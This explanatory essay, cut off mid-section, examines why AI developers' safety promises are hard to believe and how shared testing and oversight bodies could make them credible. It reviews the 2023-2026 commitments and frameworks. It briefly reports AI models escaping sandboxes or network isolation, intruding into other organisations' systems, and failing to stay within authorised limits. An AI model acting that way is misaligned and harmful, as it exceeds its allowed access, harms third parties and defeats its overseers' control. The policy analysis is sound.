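# Credible commitment by AI developers through shared testing and oversight bodies

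## Why is an AI developer's promise hard to believe?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They compete hard with one another and also make public promises about safety. One such promise is that the company will test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing it, and will hold the model back if it fails the test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) counts this willingness to delay a release as part of responsible AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

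Outsiders have good reason to doubt an AI developer's promise even when the people making it are sincere. Several proposals would therefore have competing developers hand some testing or oversight to a shared organisation, much as states use common institutions to make promises to one another. Whether this could work depends on why the promise is doubtful.

### A sincere promise that fails in June

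Suppose a developer makes the promise in January. Because of it, some customers sign contracts and a government puts off stricter rules. In June the new model fails its test, repairs will take three months, and a rival is about to release a model that is roughly as good.

Suppose the promise, if others believe it, brings the developer 150 in January, in any unit of money. In June, waiting would cost the developer 100 in business lost to the rival, while releasing the flawed model would cost it 20 on average, counting only the accidents it would have to pay for.

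| | January | June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others believe the promise, developer keeps it | +150 | −100 | +50 |
| Others believe the promise, developer breaks it | +150 | −20 | +130 |
| Nobody believes the promise, developer releases | 0 | −20 | −20 |

In January the developer wants to make the promise and keep it, because keeping a promise that others believe leaves it 70 better off than making one nobody believes. By June the contracts are in place, and the developer gets the 150 whatever it does. It would lose 100 by waiting but only about 20 by releasing, so it releases. Customers and officials who foresee this give nothing for the promise in January, so the developer ends up at −20 and the public still gets the flawed model.

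Economists call it time inconsistency when an actor sincerely prefers a plan today but will prefer to abandon it later. The classic treatment, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is about governments. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would rather have no houses. If people were certain that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses stand, the government will find it better to protect them. So people build houses there, and the army engineers then build the dams.

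The general argument takes two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the policymaker's choices, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what everyone else does, and $S$ the result the policymaker wants to make as large as possible. Other people look ahead, so $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and later $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. When the second period arrives, $x_1$ is already history, and the policymaker picks the $\pi_2$ that satisfies

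$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if every period's choice is best in this sense, given the past and given that later choices will follow the same principle. The best plan as seen from the start satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

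The extra term is the effect that expecting the later choice had on what people did earlier. In the example of the withheld model, it is the 150, which a developer deciding afresh in June has no reason to count.

Even a far-sighted, honest policymaker can face this problem. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that the policymaker considers the whole future at every step. The problem arises because no mechanism makes the later decision-maker take earlier expectations into account.

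Much of the public argument about AI developers is instead about whether they are sincere. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy ahead of a share sale to complaining that slowing down was nowhere near enough. Proof of good faith would answer the charge of marketing, but it would not change the June decision.

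A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will still be the promisor's best choice when the time comes. In the example, a penalty of more than 80 for breaking the promise would be enough, whether it came from a court, a contract or lost reputation. But somebody has to notice the breach, and if the chance of that is only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 320.

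### Hidden facts and changing incentives

The audience in January therefore has two reasons to doubt the promise. It cannot see what the developer does, and it can foresee that the developer's incentives will change. Political scientists make the same distinction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is private information, which one side knows, others cannot easily check, and the first may gain by misstating, such as a state's military strength. Another is the commitment problem, where both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but at least one would have an incentive to break it.

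A developer knows things that outsiders don't, including what its unreleased models can do, how hard its staff tried to find faults, and how much a delay would hurt. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, treats the harm from delay as unobservable. Because that harm differs by developer and by release, the paper tries a range of values instead of measuring it. Outsiders learn little from a bare announcement that a model passed its tests, since a developer whose model had failed might have announced the same thing. Brundage and colleagues also observe that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the information that developers publish.

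Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the incentive problem with two profit-seeking firms that each choose a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm's technology passes the threshold, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That chance stays the same or grows as the technology moves further past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone.

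If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with each other at the threshold cannot sustain permanent restraint in the main kind of equilibrium studied. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because each firm fears for its own profits. If the risk is in between, the same two firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

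In this model, then, competition does not always defeat restraint. The model contains no promises, but it suggests that a believable one would be worth most at intermediate levels of risk, where the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high risk the firms restrain themselves without a promise, and at low risk keeping one goes against their interest. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about losses to society would find pacing easier.

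They also show that hidden capabilities strengthen the incentive to stop cooperating. If rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond. Making everything visible would not solve the whole problem, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence and finds that perfect information eases the race in its early stages but can intensify it at the end, because a developer that sees its rival close to success may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. The proposed remedy is to combine verification with some sharing of the prize.

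There is little evidence on how people behave under this kind of pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more money right away. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

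In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent. The link between falling behind and choosing unsafe development is less certain, since it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of the two fullest specifications. Exploratory findings can arise by chance, and these players risked only their own payoff, so the experiment is consistent with the worry about rivals but is weak evidence for it.

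### Who has to believe what

Rivals need the most assurance. A rival that holds back its own model has to believe that the developer will hold back too, including in work that outsiders cannot see. Otherwise, the rival only loses the market to the developer by holding back.

Officials deciding whether to legislate need to know whether a dangerous ability exists and whether the company would address it without a legal order. Customers need to know only that the model they buy is the one the company tested and that it behaves as described. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) write in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that developers must follow good practice "and be seen to follow" it, because evidence that they do could inform purchases, investments, lawsuits and regulation.

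Investors complicate a promise to slow down, because it may alarm them even if it reassures rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering, and that xAI had raised $20 billion, while the heads of both companies were endorsing restraint. Foreign governments may interpret the promise differently. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

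The public bears much of the risk from AI but has no contract with the developer, and few people could judge a test report if they had one. Brundage and colleagues compare this to air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, norms and institutions that govern aircraft safety and pay little attention to the manufacturer's publicity.

A developer's own staff see more than any outsider, but they may doubt that their managers will stop a release after a failed test, or that it is safe to object if they don't. Recruits matter too, and Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Candidates also have private information about their own motives, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect of Amodei's request but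 worries that some candidates name the practice because they want the job.

### Promises to disclose, to be tested, to follow a standard and to stop

A developer may promise to disclose things like test results and accidents. Outsiders can read what it publishes, but they cannot easily tell what it left out. Avin and colleagues point out that a developer damages its reputation by reporting its own accidents, and that it has even less reason to report them if it cannot trust competitors to do the same.

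A promise to be tested is easier to check, because the tester knows whether the test took place. Doubts remain about whether the tester had enough time and access, and whether the developer released the same model that was tested. Allowing a test also doesn't commit the developer to act on the results.

A promise to follow a standard needs checking for as long as it lasts, and its value depends on its wording. The sample claims that Brundage and colleagues list include a commitment to follow specified rules for using data, which an inspector can check against the company's records, and a commitment to act in society's interests, which is too vague to check that way.

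A promise to stop is the hardest for a developer to keep, because it has to be kept when a rival is closest. It can also mean either that the company will stop training a model and using it internally, or only that it will not release the model, and the two are easy to confuse. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders can see whether a company has put a model on sale, but not whether it has stopped training the model or using it internally.

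### Evaluation, audit and oversight

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a protected network. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices match its description of them. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran that test properly and reported the full result. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include companies that audit themselves, and call the outside kind "third party auditing". Oversight is continuing supervision by someone who can demand information and act on it, for example by requiring repairs or blocking a release.

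Evaluation, audits and oversight each address a different doubt about the withheld model. The evaluation establishes that the model failed, and an audit can stop the developer from hiding the failure. Only oversight with real power changes the developer's choice between waiting and releasing. Avin and colleagues similarly argue that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has consequences.

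It also matters whom the checker answers to. A company that hires a testing firm usually chooses the firm, pays it, agrees the scope of the work and can hire a different one next year. A shared body is an organisation that several competing developers give some power to set standards, test, audit or decide. It can put the same questions to every member, which gives rivals evidence about one another, and its rules can stop any one member from dismissing an inconvenient examiner alone. A shared body is not necessarily strict, because its members might collectively prefer a lenient examiner.

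Amodei's September 2026 plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. This access does not require shared control, since one company could bring in such a team by itself, though a shared body could also send one to every member.

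### Why states are the usual comparison

States face a starker version of this problem when they promise rivals to limit weapons, because no authority above them can enforce the promise. Fearon calls this condition anarchy. Brundage and colleagues explain that states mostly rely on reciprocity in arms control. A government that builds a banned weapon can expect others to build it too, or to respond with sanctions or force. But a government that suspects others of cheating secretly has a reason to cheat too, to avoid falling behind.

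Some weapons agreements, including those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, have nonetheless held for long periods with limited failures. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement is more likely to succeed when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, the weapon's horror outweighs its military value, states can check on one another, and few members are needed. An agreement among frontier AI developers would need few members, but a dangerous model is much harder to define than a land mine.

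Fearon cautions that the lack of an enforcer does not explain why a particular bargain fails. An explanation also has to show who would gain by breaking the bargain, and when. This applies to companies too, and AI developers do not entirely lack an enforcer. A government can fine a company, search its offices or write its promise into law, which nobody can do to a great power. However, a company may be able to hide its work more easily than a state can, or leave an agreement with less serious consequences. How far the experience of treaties applies to AI depends on these differences.

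## How well have AI developers kept their promises so far?

Competing AI developers have jointly made voluntary public safety promises four times: at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, at the White House again in September 2026, and in Paris that November. Individual companies have also published safety frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some of these companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

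### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House (2023) announced eight more that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Each company made eight commitments. It promised to have people inside and outside the company probe its models for dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and other companies, and protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. It also promised to reward people who report flaws, help users recognize AI-made content, publish what its models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer detection.

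The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose models trailed the leaders had promised nothing about its own models. In September the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

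Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

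OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 per cent, but it hides large differences between one indicator and another:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
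| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know what a product can do. Every company also belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-led group, and membership alone met the forum indicator. Far fewer could show that they had passed on information about risks.

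Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some high scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

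The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, against about 40 per cent for the other ten companies. This is only weak evidence that a common organisation helps companies keep promises, because the members include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write safety documents, and all six were among the seven original signatories in July 2023. Companies also earned a point for membership itself on one of the 30 indicators, but that explains only about 3 percentage points of the gap.

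The study does not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. FedScoop raised the same doubt in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* in November 2024, when it asked all 16 signatories whether they would stand by their pledges under the incoming Trump administration. Only some, including Inflection, explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

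### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

A framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them, and explain how the company would keep risks below those levels. If it could not keep them there, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise covered development as well as release, and went further than anything in the 2023 commitments.

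But each company chose its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could change its approach later if it publicly explained why, and it could withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do more harm than good. It only had to explain how, "if at all", it involved governments, academics and the public.

Companies could easily keep their promise to publish safety frameworks, and anyone could check whether they had. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all published theirs by April 2025. The promise to stop would matter only when a company had a model it could not make safe, and by then the company might have rewritten its framework.

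### Exceptions for a race with rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a stricter standard. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

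In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this passage. The same update removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the framework and left it to other company policies.

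The exception has some merit, because an absolute promise is worth little if everyone expects OpenAI to abandon it under pressure, and a promise with a stated exception may be easier to keep. States use similar conditions when they limit weapons only as long as others do. But a state can sometimes count the other side's missiles, while OpenAI would have to judge a rival's safeguards largely from the outside, when it would have a commercial interest in judging them to be poor. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the conditions have been met.

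In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

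The pledge loses most of its value to rivals because it applies only to a company with a significant lead. Only one company at a time can be significantly ahead of all the others, so even if every developer adopted this rule, it would never bind more than one of them. If two companies were tied for the lead, it would bind neither. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms level at the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent restraint when the risk is low.

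The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. But it does not clearly break the Seoul text, because companies may revise their approach and set their own thresholds under that text.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers then began to limit their own work even when this required considerable sacrifice. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

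OpenAI stopped work for a second time on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network isolation and reached the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

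Anthropic also had failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

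These actions count against the view that developers never give up anything for safety. They are less clear evidence that promises bind developers. In the example of the withheld model, the developer loses 100 by waiting and an average of 20 by releasing. If a serious accident raised the expected loss from releasing to 120, the developer would wait even if it had promised nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had such accidents in public. Another failure would have made customers angrier and drawn more attention from officials, so holding back may have been the better choice for them even without a promise.

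In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, but it paused some of its training in the summer anyway. A rival could not have relied on that decision in advance.

The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed, because OpenAI did promise in its framework not to release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the company as "holding back models" when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

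The company still applies these standards to itself. According to the same post, the internal safety group "may" review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Nothing in the post gives an outsider the power to decide when training stops or restarts. The September stop also followed a security failure, but the framework's rule on halting development applies when a model reaches the Critical level of capability.

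That rule became relevant with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August when it found that Astra was approaching the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. The release began two days later, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This may have fully complied with the framework, which allows work to continue once the company has specified good enough safeguards. But OpenAI set the standard and judged that it had met it, and it was revising the rules in the same weeks.

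### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

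Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of checks. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

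This is the first of the joint promises to give an outside auditor a regular role in every signatory's system of checks. However, the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text leaves a lot open. The text contains no penalties and no rules on who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or what the board must do about a serious problem. The companies do not have to publish the audits. A shallow audit could therefore satisfy the wording, and outsiders might not be able to tell it from a thorough one.

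The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, views the accord more favorably. It sees the freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing as an advantage, and notes that a federal agency might punish companies for breaking public promises. But it also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and what would happen if a developer that had never signed entered the field.

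The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report published by CNA, gives the White House's account of the deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

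Deadlines make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But the firmest of these deadlines are for setting up the checks, and the least firm is for the first review of whether a company is complying. None of them requires a company to hold back a model that fails an audit.

### The Paris call of November 2026

Governments and companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, six weeks after the accord. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Four civil-society organisations also signed.

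The terms are broader than those of the accord. In the French presidency's summary, reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promise to do the following:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks
- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models
- create ways to shut the models down
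- strengthen their internal oversight

The signatories also agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering misuse and loss of control, and to improve the reporting of serious incidents. They will publish evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

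A public repository would address the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which gave outsiders no regular way to see what companies had done. Results would be easier to compare between companies, and missing ones would be easier to notice. But the promise covers only non-sensitive results, and the summary does not specify who decides which results are sensitive. Results showing that a model can help with hacking or weapons are among the easiest to call sensitive, even though they are among the most important for outsiders to know about.

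Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the accord in Washington, but only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris, where the published terms went further on disclosure. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign in Paris, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. xAI is not on the list of signatories either. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

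### Which promises lasted

The promises that companies kept most reliably required little sacrifice and were easy for outsiders to check. Those they weakened or dropped were hard to check, and keeping them would have put the companies at a disadvantage against competitors.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of keeping it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Yes | Low, since it also helps sales | All 16 companies did |
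| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Yes | Low | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had by April 2025 |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Hardly | Security spending, slower work | 11 of 16 published no sufficient evidence |
| Hold to a fixed level of safeguards | In part | High if a rival has fewer | OpenAI added an exception in 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | In part | Highest when rivals are close | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |

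Wang and colleagues found that some of the 2023 commitments were too vague to judge, such as the one to empower "trust and safety teams". They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been kept, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

OpenAI and Anthropic each changed their frameworks openly by publishing a new version, so the public could at least see that the promise had changed. But being able to revise a framework this way also lets a company withdraw an inconvenient promise without ever breaking it. The law limits this to some extent. OpenAI publishes a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it cannot drop those requirements by editing a document. It can still freely change the practices in its own framework that go beyond the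 law.

The promises that were easy to check were also easy to keep, so it is unclear from the record which matters more. None of the companies has yet had to keep a hard promise while an outsider with full access was checking. Hiring an auditor by 31 December will not test this, since it is visible and fairly easy to do. A harder test would come if the auditor found a serious fault in a model just before its release, while a rival had a similar model ready.

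## How could sharing authority make a promise credible?

A developer that hires its own auditor can still overrule the auditor when a rival is about to release a model. Its promise to hold back a faulty model would be easier to believe if it had already given that power away.

A developer could share authority by delegation, handing the decision to an agent outside its direct control, such as an independent testing body. It could also share authority by pooling, where several developers decide jointly and none can decide alone. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, treat these as separate choices that international organisations need not make together. An organisation may have a strong, independent secretariat while every member keeps a veto, or it may decide by majority vote but have a weak secretariat. An AI body could likewise employ excellent testers whose findings each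 member is free to ignore, or let members vote on releases using test results that each company supplied itself.

### Binding oneself through an agent

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes how a negotiator can gain strength by acting through an agent. The agent may carry instructions that are visibly hard to change, or may have different incentives from the person it represents. In an accident claim, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next claim.

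One of Schelling's numerical examples shows why handing over a decision can be advantageous. One player chooses I or II, and a second player then chooses i or ii. An agent also receives something from each outcome but at first has no say.

| | First player chooses I | First player chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Answer i | First 3, second 5, agent 2 | First 2, second 0, agent 1 |
| Answer ii | First 4, second 0, agent 1 | First 5, second 1, agent 0 |

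If the second player answers for itself, it will meet I with i and II with ii, since those answers pay it more. The first player foresees this and chooses II, which gives the first player 5 and the second player 1. If the second player instead irreversibly lets the agent choose the answer, the agent will choose i, because i always pays the agent more. The first player can then expect only 2 from II, so it chooses I, and the second player gets 5. Even if the second player has to pay the agent's 2 out of this, it keeps 3, more than the 1 it would get by answering for itself.

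Customers and officials have to decide whether to rely on an AI developer's safety promise before the developer decides whether to keep it. They have a reason to rely on it if they know that an agent will hold back any model that fails its test, whatever a rival is doing.

Sharing authority does not make a promise credible if the developer can take the decision back. Schelling discusses a house buyer who bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The bet strengthens his position only while the third party refuses to release him from it. If he has made the same bet with many people, bringing them all into the negotiation may be impractical. Similarly, a developer might persuade a single hired auditor to waive a penalty but would find it harder to persuade four competitors.

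### Why lenders began to trust the English Crown

A developer's concern for its reputation may not be enough to make people believe its promises. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why such concern was not enough for English kings. A king who wanted to borrow again had a reason to repay his debts, but wars put kings' survival at risk, and a king who might lose his throne gave little weight to future loans. A developer that fears losing its market for good may give just as little weight to its future reputation.

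In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. He paid the interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, lowered the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority, and repaid the principal only in 1628.

After England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also gained the right to audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Because Parliament represented wealthy people, the kind of people who lent to the Crown could now block a default. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans. If the Crown had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its payments, so a default would have cut the Crown off from money it still needed.

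The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6 to 8 per cent by the end of the decade and 3 per cent by the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have lent so much more at lower rates unless they thought the risk had fallen.

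The new constitution alone may not have made the Crown's promises credible, because lenders still charged 14 per cent several years after the Revolution. Parliament had also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which made it easier for the Crown to repay and gave it less reason to default. The Crown accepted its new limits partly because that revenue let William fight a major war against France. A shared AI body would similarly have to offer developers something in return for the freedom they give up.

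### Why European states shared power

Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) explains European integration partly as a way for states to make their promises credible. *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?* (Jupille and Parsons, 2022) summarises this theory before criticising it. In the theory, governments decide what they want, strike a bargain, and then design institutions to hold each other to it. In trade, they all gain if they remove their barriers together, but each gains more if it keeps its own barriers while the others remove theirs. They therefore delegated some powers to the European Commission, the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank, and pooled others by agreeing to accept majority votes.

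The theory is influential, but the evidence for it is disputed. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig, in *Liberal Intergovernmentalism*, say it has become the baseline for research on regional integration. Jupille and Parsons reply that they found no positive empirical assessment of the whole theory by anyone except Moravcsik. They also cite his own estimate that the forces in his theory, acting alone, would probably have produced something closer to a free trade area. If he is right, the need for credible promises does not fully explain why European institutions became so strong.

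Moravcsik also concedes that the Court's decisions went well beyond what most governments had foreseen or wanted. Developers would run the same risk with a shared tester, because a tester independent enough for outsiders to believe could also make decisions that its founders dislike.

A shared institution can be useful even if it cannot punish anyone. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is a standard source for the idea that states value institutions for the information they provide. Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) models this role precisely for trade agreements. In the model, the institution only checks whether a government that suspended its obligations has paid the agreed price and reports the result to the other governments, which do any punishing themselves.

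### When a member complies, cheats or leaves

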